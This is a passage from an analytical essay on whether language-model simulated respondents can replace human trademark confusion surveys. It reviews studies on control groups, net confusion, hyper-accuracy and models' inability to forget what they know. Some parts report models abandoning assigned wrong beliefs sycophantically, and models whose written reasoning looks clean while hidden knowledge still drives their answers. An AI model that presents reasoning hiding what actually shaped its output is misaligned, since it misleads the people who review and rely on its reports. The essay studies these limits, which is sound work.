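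Cummins proposes, among other remedies, fixing the method in advance and registering it publicly. This prevents an expert from choosing a method for its result, but only if nobody has already run the simulation. Human surveys have a similar problem with pilot tests, which usually involve 25 to 75 people. Diamond and colleagues note that experts may have to disclose pilots on which they base their opinions, but the duty is less clear if another consultant ran the pilot and the expert learned of it only through the lawyers' advice. With a model, that consultant could try hundreds of versions and pass on the one with the most favorable result. It would be safer for both sides to agree on the settings before either runs the model, though even an agreed prompt could be bad.

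Another remedy is for the expert to report results from every reasonable combination of settings. If they ranged from 1% to 29%, the court would learn that the method couldn't answer its question. If they all fell between 13% and 17%, the expert's choice of settings would matter much less, though every version could still share an error.

Cummins also tried choosing the best settings using half of the human respondents and testing them on the other half. With 500 people this worked fairly well, as the correlation with the human pattern fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. With 85 people it failed, because the settings matched the first half almost exactly but gave −0.02 for the second half, where the human figure was 0.36. This method also needs human answers to the same questions.

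### Reasons given for an answer

Eveready surveys include the question "Why do you say that?" because the company a respondent names doesn't show the reason for the answer. Suppose two people wrongly say that Colgate makes Goldgate. When asked why, one says the names are nearly the same, and the other says Colgate makes most toothpaste. Only the first explanation suggests that the similar names caused the mistake.

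Sorting these explanations takes judgment, as the Tropicana case showed. In a case involving Revlon, the court gave a survey no weight because the coding was inconsistent and subjective. Academic researchers usually have several people code the answers without knowing the purpose of the study, then check how often the coders agree.

Models' written reasons differ from people's in ways that would affect this sorting. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared answers to an open question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical model answer was 31 words long and made four points, compared with 12 words and one point for people. The models' answers were also more alike. Longer answers would give each simulated respondent more chances to count as confused under the Winebud survey's rule, which counted any mention of Anheuser-Busch or its brands as confusion.

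In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) checked whether simulated reasons matched real ones. They showed 94 Indian women three sunscreen ideas: one Ayurvedic, one from a dermatologist and one expensive and Korean. The women rated how likely they were to buy each product and explained why. Two OpenAI models then classified the explanations without seeing the ratings. They marked each of seven kinds of reason, such as price or trust in the evidence, as favouring the purchase, opposing it or absent.

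Pandey and Jajoo then trained a simple statistical model to predict the ratings from the product and the women's characteristics and reasons. They tested it on women who were not in its training data, replacing these women's real reasons with others. Gemma 4 31B wrote the simulated answers, either as one respondent or as a mixture of a sceptic, an enthusiast and someone in between.

| Reasons given to the statistical model | Average error on the five-point scale |
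|---|---|
| The woman's own | 0.63 |
| None | 0.92 |
| Shuffled between answers | 1.00 |
| Simulated, mixture of three attitudes | 1.01 |
| Simulated, one respondent | 1.14 |

Predictions were worse with the simulated reasons than with no reasons. The simulated reasons' overlap with the real ones was about 0.20, where 1 would mean exactly the same kinds of reason. A stricter test with a GPT-5 model on 30 difficult cases had the same overlap and no exact matches. Pandey and Jajoo call the main problem "concept echoing", meaning that the models repeated a product's selling points as reasons to buy it. One woman doubted that plant ingredients could protect her skin, but a simulated answer might list those ingredients as an attraction. In the single-respondent version, Gemma recovered 56% of the women's favourable reasons but only 23% of their objections.

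The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. The women explained their ratings after giving them, so their comments revealed whether they liked the product. Counting positive and negative reasons predicted the ratings slightly better than the seven categories did, with an error of 0.59. The models had to infer each woman's opinion from her background and habits, and even statistical methods trained on the real reasons could predict most of those reasons only modestly well from that information. The study is also small and covers a single type of product. But a simulated Eveready survey would lack the same information, since a persona prompt rarely includes what a buyer thinks of a brand.

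Maier and colleagues consider the detail in simulated answers an advantage, because real customers often write little more than "It's good". A company trying to improve a product may well find the extra detail useful, but in a trademark case, concept echoing could be seriously misleading. The name is one of the most prominent things on a package, so a model that names Colgate as the maker of Goldgate is likely to cite the similar names as its reason, whether or not the similarity produced its answer.

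## Control groups and the effect of changing one feature

Some people guess, or name the best-known brand no matter what they see. A raw confusion rate of 30% for Goldgate could therefore mean that the name misleads many buyers, or only that Colgate is famous.

### Net confusion

The control group is there to tell these apart. Suppose its members see the same box with the name Brightmint on it, and 12% of them name Colgate. Net confusion is then

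30% − 12% = 18 percentage points.

Each person sees a randomly chosen box, so both groups should contain the same share of people who guess or name Colgate out of habit, apart from sampling error. The 18-point difference estimates how many more people name Colgate because of the name Goldgate.

That estimate depends heavily on the choice of control, as these invented figures show.

| Control | Share of control group naming Colgate | Net confusion |
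|---|---|---|
| Brightmint, same red box | 12% | 18 points |
| Brightmint, plain green box | 6% | 24 points |
| Goldgait, same red box | 26% | 4 points |

If the lawsuit concerns only the name, the green box is too different. It removes the red colour along with the name, so the net figure for the name includes 6 points that the colour produced. Goldgait is too similar, because it would mislead most of the people whom Goldgate misleads, and subtracting its rate would hide nearly all of the confusion. But if the makers of Colgate also claim that the red box copies their packaging, the green box becomes the better control. A control that resembles another brand can also inflate the net figure. If the control were called Crestmint, for example, some people who would otherwise have guessed Colgate would say Crest.

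A simulated survey can get the raw rates wrong and the net figure right, or the reverse. A model that returns 45% for Goldgate and 27% for Brightmint overstates both rates but still gives the correct net figure of 18 points. Another model that returns 30% and 25% gives a net figure of only 5 points, but a researcher who compared only the test groups would choose it because its 30% matches the human result exactly.

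### Accurate answers and inaccurate differences

Researchers have found a way to measure this kind of mistake, though not yet with trademarks. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) uses an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku used the participants' profiles to predict their belief in climate change, their support for climate policies and how much they would do in a task that benefited the environment.

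On scales from 0 to 100, the models' predictions of people's answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average. Two conventional regression methods trained on human data did only slightly better, with errors of 23 to 24 points. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with only about 4 for the regressions. In the Goldgate survey, a 9-point error would turn net confusion of 18 points into 9 or 27.

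Li and Ji also chose between prompts by checking which best reproduced the answers of people who had seen no message, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. The prompt that did best included examples of answers from similar people. It gave the most accurate answers for all three models, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude's error for the effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt, which took the model through a psychological theory of environmental behaviour, made the estimated effects more accurate in eight of the nine combinations but did not consistently improve the answers.

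All three models were small and cheap, and larger ones may do better. Still, an expert who tuned a simulation to match the raw confusion rates in old surveys could make its net figures worse without noticing. Simulating individuals accurately doesn't guarantee accurate effects either. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) cites 11 behavioural economics experiments in which simulations predicted individuals' answers well but reproduced only about half of the effects.

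### When one change brings others with it

Gui and Toubia think part of the problem lies in how researchers borrow the design of human experiments. A survey participant already has an age, a shopping history and a memory of what toothpaste costs, and showing her a different box of toothpaste changes none of these. A simulated respondent has only the details in the prompt and those the model fills in, and the model may fill in different details when the box changes.

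In a 2025 version of the paper, they tested this by setting the price of each of 40 ordinary grocery products, such as Coca-Cola and Tylenol, at 11 levels from zero to twice the normal price. They asked GPT-4o-mini to fill in missing details about the shopping trip. Raising a product's price led the model to give a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a later expiry date. These guesses are sensible, since prices in real shops tend to move together, but the experiment was supposed to change only one product's price.

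Gui and Toubia then asked the model whether it would buy each product, and put the same question to about 1,000 Americans. People's demand fell as the price rose, but the model's demand rose at first and then fell. This pattern remained when they left out the price of zero, which would rarely have appeared in the model's training text.

The formal version of their argument uses a distinction from statistics. *P*(*Y* | *D*) is the chance of a purchase, *Y*, when the price happens to be *D*. *P*(*Y* | do(*D*)) is the chance of a purchase when somebody sets the price to *D* and changes nothing else. A prompt that includes only "the price is $4" could mean either. If the two probabilities differ, no model, however advanced, can give a single answer that is right for both. The argument is correct, but it doesn't establish how large the error will be or that a model will choose the wrong reading.

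Changing Goldgate to Brightmint could cause the same problem. Suppose that regular Colgate users name Colgate 40% of the time when they see Goldgate and 16% of the time when they see Brightmint, while other buyers do so 20% and 8% of the time. If half of all buyers use Colgate, the overall rates are 30% and 12%, as before. Now suppose that the name Goldgate makes the model simulate a Colgate user 80% of the time, while Brightmint leaves the share at half. The simulated rates are then 36% and 12%, so net confusion is 24 points instead of 18. The extra 6 points come from a change in who the simulated buyers are.

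Some of the model's inferences are legitimate, because people also draw conclusions from what they see. If the name Goldgate makes a shopper think of Colgate, that is the effect the survey is meant to measure. The expert has to separate what a name would make a real buyer believe from what it makes the model assume about the buyer, but can't tell from the answers alone which one has changed.

### Adding details or revealing the experiment

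Putting the missing details into the prompt only partly solves the problem. When Gui and Toubia gave the model 500 personas for each product, with ages, incomes and other characteristics, its demand curve improved but still did not match the human one. They then fixed the price of a rival to Coca-Cola at $8.26. All the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola when it cost that much or less, and none did when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the rival's price, but the prompt had drawn attention to it. In another test, accuracy improved as the researchers added characteristics to the personas, then fell as they added more, up to 30.

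In an Eveready survey, the expert could list the other toothpastes in the shop, including Colgate, to keep the model from inferring a different shelf for each name. But naming Colgate in the prompt makes the survey more like a Squirt survey.

Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment. In their revised prompt, they explain that researchers drew the price at random from a given range and that each customer saw only one price. This reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60% for every OpenAI model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the chance of a purchase fell from 53 to 40 percentage points.

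An error of 40 points is still very large, so ambiguity about the price can't have been the only problem. Fine-tuning the same model on people's answers about other kinds of products helped much more. Its error fell to 13 points without an explanation of the experiment, and to 11 points when the explanation was included in both training and testing. The revised prompt also changed the model's role from "a customer" to "an expert in predicting customer behavior", so some of the gain from that prompt may have come from the new role.

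In that new role, the model forecasts a survey instead of answering one, which is a drawback for anyone who wants simulated respondents. Human surveys hide their purpose so that people won't try to give the answer the researcher wants. If researchers tell the model that customers saw either "Goldgate" or "Brightmint", the purpose is easy to guess, because only one of the names resembles a famous brand.

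The forecast can also depend on which conditions the prompt mentions. In an earlier version of their paper, Gui and Toubia found that GPT-4o-mini predicted different demand when they described one experiment covering all the prices than when they described two experiments covering half each. Telling the model to ignore the range of prices did not solve this, although the newer models o1-mini and o1-preview were more consistent. In a trademark case, the predicted confusion for Goldgate might change with the control that the expert describes in the prompt. The answers of people in the test group can't change in this way because they never see the control.

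### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence that models can predict differences between conditions comes from a much larger collection of studies. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, covers 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants, all from nationally representative American samples. GPT-4 simulated people's responses in each condition, and the researchers calculated the predicted effects by comparing those responses across conditions. An earlier version from 2024 reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects, and the published version reported that GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people.

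These simulations did not tell the model about the experiment, so the confounding that worries Gui and Toubia evidently doesn't invalidate every comparison. Memory of the results can't fully explain the correlation. Many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended, and the correlation stayed high for those that nobody had published or posted by then. It was lower for a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, but still comparable to the correlation for experts' combined forecasts.

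The predicted effects were too large. Bickley, an economist who wrote about the published paper, puts them at around twice the real size. A correlation doesn't reveal this error, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. The error hardly matters to a researcher choosing the most promising of ten messages. In a trademark case, though, it could turn 9 points of net confusion into 18 and make a weak survey look respectable.

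Variance collapse makes it unlikely that the exaggeration is always twofold, so an expert probably can't correct for it by halving the result. Suppose a model always gives the most common answer. If 55% of people in the test group and 45% in the control group are confused, the model's rates will be 100% and 0%, which turns a difference of 10 points into 100. With the Goldgate rates of 30% and 12%, the model's rates will both be 0%, and the effect will disappear. Real models are rarely this extreme, but the example shows why a correction based on opinion experiments might not suit a confusion survey, where most people in both groups usually give an answer that doesn't count as confused.

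*The AI interviewer* cites a similar result from Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. They reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are cases in which one factor changes the effect of another. Trademark disputes often involve interactions. For example, a similar name might confuse new dentists but not experienced ones, or it might confuse people only when the box is also red.

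In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to repeat three foreign policy experiments on bias. One tested whether people take more risks when outcomes are described as lives lost instead of lives saved. When participants decided alone, the simulations gave the right overall result in all three experiments. When participants discussed the decision in groups or advised a leader, the simulations got the direction of the effect right in five of six comparisons. The human results were published in 2022, and the effect of describing lives as lost or saved has been in psychology textbooks for decades, so GPT-4o could have learned what to expect.

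Predicting the direction of an effect is also less impressive in a trademark case than in these experiments. More people will obviously name Colgate after seeing Goldgate than after seeing Brightmint. The two sides argue about whether the difference is 5 percentage points or 25, and models have been much worse at predicting the size of an effect than its direction.

### Reasonable people

Two studies test models on legal questions that, like trademark confusion, depend on what ordinary people think. Judges often have to decide how a "reasonable person" would behave or understand something, and they usually do so without a survey.

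Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three published experiments with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The first was about negligence, or carelessness that makes someone liable for harm. Law textbooks emphasise whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it prevented, but both people and the models gave more weight to whether others normally take the precaution. In the second, on consent, both judged that a lie about the basic nature of a transaction undermines consent more than a lie about something that matters more to the person deceived. In the third, on contracts, both judged hidden fees to be more enforceable than fair.

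Arbel guarded against two ways a model could succeed without having learned how people judge. The first was reciting the law. Arbel used scenarios unlikely to appear in training data, and reciting a textbook would also have given the wrong answer about negligence. The second was guessing what the researcher wanted. Each session started afresh and contained only one version of a scenario, so the model couldn't compare versions and adjust its answers. But the original experiments had already been published, so the training data might have included their findings even if it didn't include the exact scenarios.

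Arbel advises hiding the other conditions from the model, because a prompt that includes them may lead it to produce the difference the user seems to expect. Gui and Toubia instead advise revealing them, because the model may otherwise change things that should stay the same. Which risk is worse probably depends on the task. Arbel's scenarios spell out most of the relevant facts, so the model has less to fill in. A trademark survey that shows a photograph of a toothpaste box carries both risks, because the photograph leaves out nearly everything about the buyer and the shop, and the survey's purpose is unusually easy to infer from the two names. An expert could run both versions of the prompt and see how far the net figures differ.

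The models differed from people mostly on the size of effects. Arbel found that they were better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters, and that their ratings exaggerated some effects and understated others. If the same happened with packaging, a model's ratings might correctly show that both the name and the colour of Goldgate contribute to confusion, but give a net figure that is too high for one and too low for the other.

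*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, by Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco of Duke University, compares 26 models from 2024 and 2025 with 500 people on 25 questions about reasonable amounts, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Each model answered each question 20 times. The researchers conclude that the models did fairly well and that no typical model answer was wildly different from the human one. That seems generous for at least one question, which asked how long the government could reasonably detain an immigrant before removal. The median human answer was 10 days, and the median model answer was 90. The medians were much closer on many other questions, such as 12 and 15 minutes for a police traffic stop. The models also varied less than people on most questions, and nearly all of them answered 24 hours to the landlord question.

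The study could have tested a difference between conditions, but it asked the models only for reasonable amounts. About half of the people gave reasonable amounts and the other half gave ideal amounts. If the models had also set the ideal detention 80 days too high, subtracting one amount from the other would have cancelled the error, as it can in net confusion. Without the models' ideal amounts, the study supports only a claim about raw levels. The models may also have read the 2018 paper that 13 of the questions came from, though the other 12 were new.

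### Models alongside a human control group

Models might be more useful for improving a human survey than for replacing it. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* calls simulated experiments an unreliable substitute for people and studies how predictions could supplement human answers. Suppose an expert surveys a modest number of people in both groups and has a model predict the same people's answers. If the model's net figure is 6 points too high for them, the expert can subtract 6 points from the model's figure for a much larger simulated sample. The human answers correct the model's average error, and the model makes the estimate more precise if it can predict which people will be confused. In Zhu and colleagues' foreign-policy experiments, adding model predictions sometimes improved estimates from human samples that overrepresented certain groups.

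A model could also help choose the control. An expert with 30 possible names could use it to discard those that bring Crest or another famous brand to mind, then test the remaining few on people. A rough ranking is enough for this, as it is for screening new brand names.

Some problems with a simulated control group show up even without human data. The controls Brightmint and Freshleaf should prompt mentions of Colgate at about the same rate. If the simulated rate is 8% for one and 20% for the other, the model is reacting to something other than resemblance to Colgate. Li and Ji ran a similar check by rewriting the climate messages. GPT-4o-mini's predictions generally followed the direction of the argument for beliefs and policy support, but not for action. Removing the persuasive content from a message about scientific agreement raised its predicted effect by about 3.5 points, while reversing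 the argument lowered it by only about 1.3.

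## Whether a model that knows the answer can imitate someone who is mistaken

A control group can remove guesses from a simulated survey but can't add mistakes that the simulated respondents never make. Real buyers make mistakes because they know little about who owns which brand, pay little attention in shops and remember the senior mark badly. Curtis and Platts (2023), in *How AI Chatbots Could Change Trademark Law*, call trademark law "a law built on human imperfections". A language model, by contrast, has usually read who owns each brand and may have read about the lawsuit too.

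As an argument, the worry runs like this.

1. Confused buyers hold a false belief about who makes or approves a product because of something they don't know, notice or remember.
2. The model has the facts that those buyers lack.
3. Telling the model to answer as a buyer doesn't stop those facts from affecting its answers.
4. Simulated respondents will therefore be confused at a different rate from real buyers.

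Missing facts about brands explain much confusion, but not all of it. The respondent who thought that the makers of Bad Spaniels "had to get" permission presumably knew Jack Daniel's well and was mistaken about the law. Curtis and Platts also report that Lord Justice Arnold, an English appeal judge, asked whether software that had learned never to mistake NIKF for NIKE might still link the two. A well-informed model could wrongly link two companies without losing any of its information, as long as that information didn't show whether they were connected.

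### What a model knows that a buyer doesn't

Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that current models are poor stand-ins for human readers because they are trained on far more text than people encounter. A typical English-speaking child has come across at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model predicts "Tupelo", but many people never learned that or have forgotten it. Until about 2022, models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting how long people take to read each word. Since then the relationship has reversed. The mismatch with human readers is particularly clear for proper names and is worse in larger models.

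Knowledge of brands also affects what models report seeing. *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (2025) reports that vision models shown a logo without lettering, such as the McDonald's arches, tended to report the brand name as visible text. Memory can mislead models too. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that Kimi-K3 often named the public figures originally shown in famous photographs even though the researchers had replaced their faces.

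Court opinions are public, so a model may also have learned who made Bad Spaniels and that 29% of survey respondents were counted as confused. It could then report 0% confusion based on the true maker, or repeat the survey's 29%, and a court could learn nothing about buyers from either answer.

Extra knowledge can raise the confusion rate as well as lower it. Suppose that a share *r* of respondents in an Eveready survey remember the senior mark well enough to name it, a share *k* know who really makes the junior product, and a share *l* of everyone else would infer a connection. If these are independent, the confusion rate is

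*r* × (1 − *k*) × *l*.

In an invented example, 50% of buyers remember the senior mark, 10% of those know the true maker, and 40% of those who remember the mark but don't know the maker are confused. That makes 18% of all buyers confused. A model that remembers every senior mark but is otherwise like the buyers would show 36%. If it also knew the true maker 90% of the time, it would show 4%. If it knew the true maker 55% of the time, it would show the correct 18%, but only because its two errors cancelled out. An expert therefore can't use the argument above to decide which way to adjust a simulated result.

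Models also have a nearly perfect memory for the prompt. Oh and Linzen describe tests in which a text repeated an earlier passage. Models predicted the repeated words with almost complete certainty, while people did not. In a Squirt survey that shows two products one after the other, people have to remember the first while they look at the second, but a model has both in its prompt.

### Telling a model to forget

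An expert could tell the model to ignore what it knows about the brands. Forecasting researchers have tested this kind of instruction because they want to test models on past events without letting them use the outcomes.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what anyone could have known before January 2023. Some of the events happened before the end of every model's training data, so the models had probably been trained on the outcomes. Others happened afterward, so the models could not have known the outcomes. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets, but 52% of the gap between the sets remained.

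The later questions might just have been harder, so Li and colleagues looked at events from the last three months of 2024, which DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered but GPT-5.1's did not. They scored forecasts by the squared distance between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, which suggests that DeepSeek's earlier advantage came from knowing the outcomes.

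The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues think heavily reported events are harder for models to suppress. If the same is true of brands, knowledge of famous marks will be the hardest to suppress, and those are the marks that owners prefer to test with an Eveready survey.

The three models trained specifically for reasoning had larger gaps than the other six, even though nearly 99% of their written reasoning contained no forbidden information. A rival expert might therefore read a simulated respondent's reasoning and find nothing wrong, even though the model's knowledge was still affecting the answer.

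### Imitating people who get things wrong

The best-known early evidence comes from Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. They had OpenAI's models answer ten general-knowledge questions as people with various surnames. For five of the questions, they had answers from 52 real people to compare with the models' answers.

On those five questions, the median answer from text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 (added in a 2023 revision) was exactly right, as was every answer in the middle half. On another question, most of the simulated people knew that aluminium melts at 660°C. Larger models had imitated people better than smaller ones in three other experiments, but here the trend was, if anything, the opposite. Aher and colleagues called this a "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspected that training models to be truthful had caused it.

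Making more mistakes would not be enough, because they also have to be the mistakes that people make. He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Alignment*, measured this with a standard model from educational testing. In that model, a person of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*))).

Researchers estimated the difficulty of 50 questions for people and for simulated people, then correlated the two sets of estimates. To show why test scores are not enough, they shuffled each real student's right and wrong answers among the questions. Every student kept the same score, but the difficulties estimated from the shuffled answers had a correlation of 0.07 with the original ones.

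| Task in He-Yueya and colleagues | Human ceiling | Best persona prompt | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Toddlers' vocabulary | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Spanish vocabulary on Duolingo | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

GPT-4 had only one type of prompt per task because it was expensive to run, so the comparison is slightly unfair to it. Still, the smallest Llama model tested (8 billion parameters) matched or beat GPT-4 on all three tasks. In a trademark case, a model could give confused answers about 20% of products overall, but about different products from the ones that confuse people. Raising the temperature to produce more mistakes probably wouldn't fix this. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) reports that a higher temperature did not make models vary the way people do in simulated negotiations.

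Newer models have not become better at playing weak students. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 models take medical, English and college-admission tests, first normally and then as a student with limited mastery of the subject. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. On the medical questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 93.9%, while GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher when playing a weak student. Of the third of medical questions that real candidates found hardest, 70.4% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. The researchers deliberately kept the prompts' description of a weak student brief, so more detailed prompts might have worked better.

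Some models can imitate a mistaken person when the prompt describes the mistake in detail. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin and Bauer (2026) told 13 models exactly which false belief to hold, for example that Python always evaluates both halves of an "and" condition. Each of the 60 questions had a wrong answer that matched the belief. Opus 5 chose that answer 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 95.0%, compared with 38.3% for the small Qwen2.5 7B. A Qwen model specialised in programming chose it only 45.0% of the time. Its written reasoning started from the false belief, then switched to solving the problem.

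This is good evidence that strong models can make a mistake on request, but it is less useful for surveys than it seems. Suppose an expert tells 25 of 100 simulated buyers to believe that every red toothpaste box comes from Colgate's maker. About 24 of them will name Colgate when they see Goldgate's red box. That 24% reflects the expert's decision about how many buyers hold the belief, which is what the survey was supposed to find out.

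Models may also give up a mistake easily. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) had seven models play students who had given a wrong answer in maths. A simulated teacher then explained the relevant misconception, explained an unrelated one, or said only that the answer was wrong. On arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B switched to the right answer 96%, 94% and 93% of the time, respectively. It evidently solved the problem again whatever the teacher said. The explanation affected weaker models slightly more, and it affected a reasoning version of one model no more than the ordinary version.

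Do and colleagues did not tell the models which misconception had caused the error, which made the role harder to play. But several models first explained the wrong answer in a way that fitted the misconception well, then abandoned it. The study did not compare the models with real students, some of whom would surely also change an answer after hearing that it was wrong. An Eveready survey never corrects people, but it does ask them why they gave their answer, and that question might be enough to make a model reconsider.

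Stronger models are much better at acting out a false belief that someone describes to them, but they are no better, and sometimes worse, at setting aside their own knowledge. The evidence on setting aside knowledge is older. It comes from tests of models from 2025 or earlier, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 are from 2026. But longer reasoning seems unlikely to help. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) reports that longer reasoning moved eight models towards near-perfect memory in a decision task, making them less like people in that respect.

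Giving the model more information about a person doesn't reliably make it less knowledgeable or less rational either. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) simulated individuals using their answers to more than 500 questions, including tests of cognitive ability. Across 19 new studies, the correlation between people's answers and those of their simulated versions averaged only 0.20. The researchers list "hyper-rationality" among five systematic distortions in the simulations. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also found that such simulations made decisions more like the idealized rational agent of economics than like people.

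### Predicting mistakes and making them

A model could estimate a confusion rate accurately in two ways. It could predict how many people would be mistaken, as a teacher who knows the answer to a question can guess how many pupils will miss it. Or it could simulate individual buyers and count how many make the mistake. The first method doesn't require the model to set aside what it knows, so the argument that the model knows too much applies mainly to the second.

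Li, Chen and colleagues used language models to estimate question difficulty in two ways. First, they showed each model a question with its correct answer and had it estimate how hard students would find it. Second, they treated the 21 models as a class of students and worked out which questions were hard for the models. The table shows how the results of each method correlate with the difficulty for real students.

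| Test in Li, Chen and colleagues | Outside, average model | Outside, GPT-4.1 | Inside, all 21 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| English reading | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| SAT maths | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The researchers' conclusion that the inside method does worse holds only against the better predictors. The average model's predictions were about as good as the inside results. GPT-5 was a worse predictor than the older GPT-4.1, with an average correlation of 0.34 against 0.44.

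Opinion surveys give clearer support to the outside method. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 questions about economics from an American survey and measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the human results. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo model had an error of 43% when it answered as individual people and 19% when it directly predicted the percentage of people choosing each option. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on prediction, had an error of 14%. For comparison, splitting the answers evenly between the options gave an error of 27%.

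Base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants, were better at answering as individuals, with errors of 25–27% compared with 37–46% for the assistant versions. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that an assistant model answers as an assistant playing a voter, which makes its voters too similar. The smallest base model did better by answering as individuals than its assistant version did by predicting. Base models may therefore be worth trying for confusion surveys, but developers don't release the base versions of their most capable models.

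Earlier studies also found a gap between predicting and answering. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) reported that models described the spread of human opinion more accurately than they reproduced it. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), predicting and answering disagreed about the most likely answer to a large fraction of questions across six models. These studies concern opinions, so they are only indirect evidence about trademarks.

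For now, an expert who wants a rough confusion rate should probably ask a strong model to predict it. The prediction depends on what people have written about similar cases, so this method is weakest for new marks, where a company would most like a forecast. The survey result from an old dispute may be in the model's training data, but a prediction for a new mark has to be based on similar earlier disputes, without information on how many buyers currently recognise the senior mark or where shops will put the new product.

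A model could also appear to predict well by always giving a typical figure. Suppose five surveys found confusion of 8%, 15%, 20%, 27% and 30%. A model that answered 20% every time would be off by only 6.8 percentage points on average, but its answers wouldn't distinguish a strong case from a weak one. Parties also choose which surveys to put before a court, so the typical published figure may differ from the typical figure for a pair of similar marks.

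The exam study resembles this situation, because the models had no record of how students had answered each question. Their predictions clustered too closely together and made the questions look easier than they were. A model that made a similar error in a trademark case would predict too little confusion. Models can sometimes predict results they haven't seen, however. GPT-4 ranked the effects in unpublished social science experiments well, although it exaggerated their size.

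### Possible remedies

Inventing both brands would keep the model from knowing the answer. To test whether resemblance leads models to the same false beliefs as people, a researcher could teach both groups an invented senior mark, show them a similar junior one later, and compare how often each group assumes a shared source. But people would forget part of the senior mark before seeing the junior one, while the model would still have it in the prompt. An invented mark also lacks the years of advertising and use that make people think of Colgate. If the researcher invents only the junior mark, as Hal Poret did with Kixx, people can draw on real memories of the senior one. But so can the model, and it probably remembers Kix far more reliably than they do.

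If the researcher used real products launched after the model's training data ended, the data would contain neither the true answer nor the court case. Li, Wang and colleagues recommend the equivalent for forecasting because their tests showed that instructions don't make a model ignorant. The researcher would have to turn off web search, and the model would still know too much about the senior mark. Suitable disputes are also scarce, and each new model makes some of them unusable because its training data are more recent.

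Withholding facts about the brands from the prompt doesn't remove what the model already knows. If an expert blurs the manufacturer's name on a package, the model may still recall it from the brand name alone. Stronger instructions are another option. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) used a prompt telling the model that it must assume it "never learned" anything from after a given date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reduced the leakage of later knowledge with a different prompting method, but warns that the method can't guarantee true forgetting.

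Confusion depends on some memory of the senior mark, so the model should not forget the mark completely. Each simulated buyer needs the right partial memory, perhaps of a red box and a name that starts with a hard "c" or "g". The expert would have to ask real buyers to find out how many remember that much.

Training on human errors is the most promising remedy, although the results are mixed. Do and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples of students who changed their minds only after a relevant explanation, and it became much more selective. On arithmetic, the difference between its correction rate after a relevant explanation and its average correction rate after the other two responses rose by about 56 percentage points. Some of the improvement carried over to a different set of maths problems. But another model had written the examples, so they showed how students ought to behave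 rather than how real students do.

Training on real data has helped less consistently. He-Yueya and colleagues found that models trained on students' actual answers beat the best persona prompt for toddlers' vocabulary, but not for maths or Spanish. Even for vocabulary, the best trained model was only as informative about new words as data from 10 to 20 real children. Centaur, a model trained on people's behaviour in psychology experiments, performed near chance in the decision task from *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* and did not reproduce the strategy people used.

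Training can also spread a mistake too widely. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models that learned a single misconception applied it to problems where it didn't belong. A model trained on confused answers might likewise report a connection between any two toothpastes. Training on ten misconceptions at once did not damage correct answers, which suggests that the training data should include many kinds of confused answer, along with answers from people who weren't confused.

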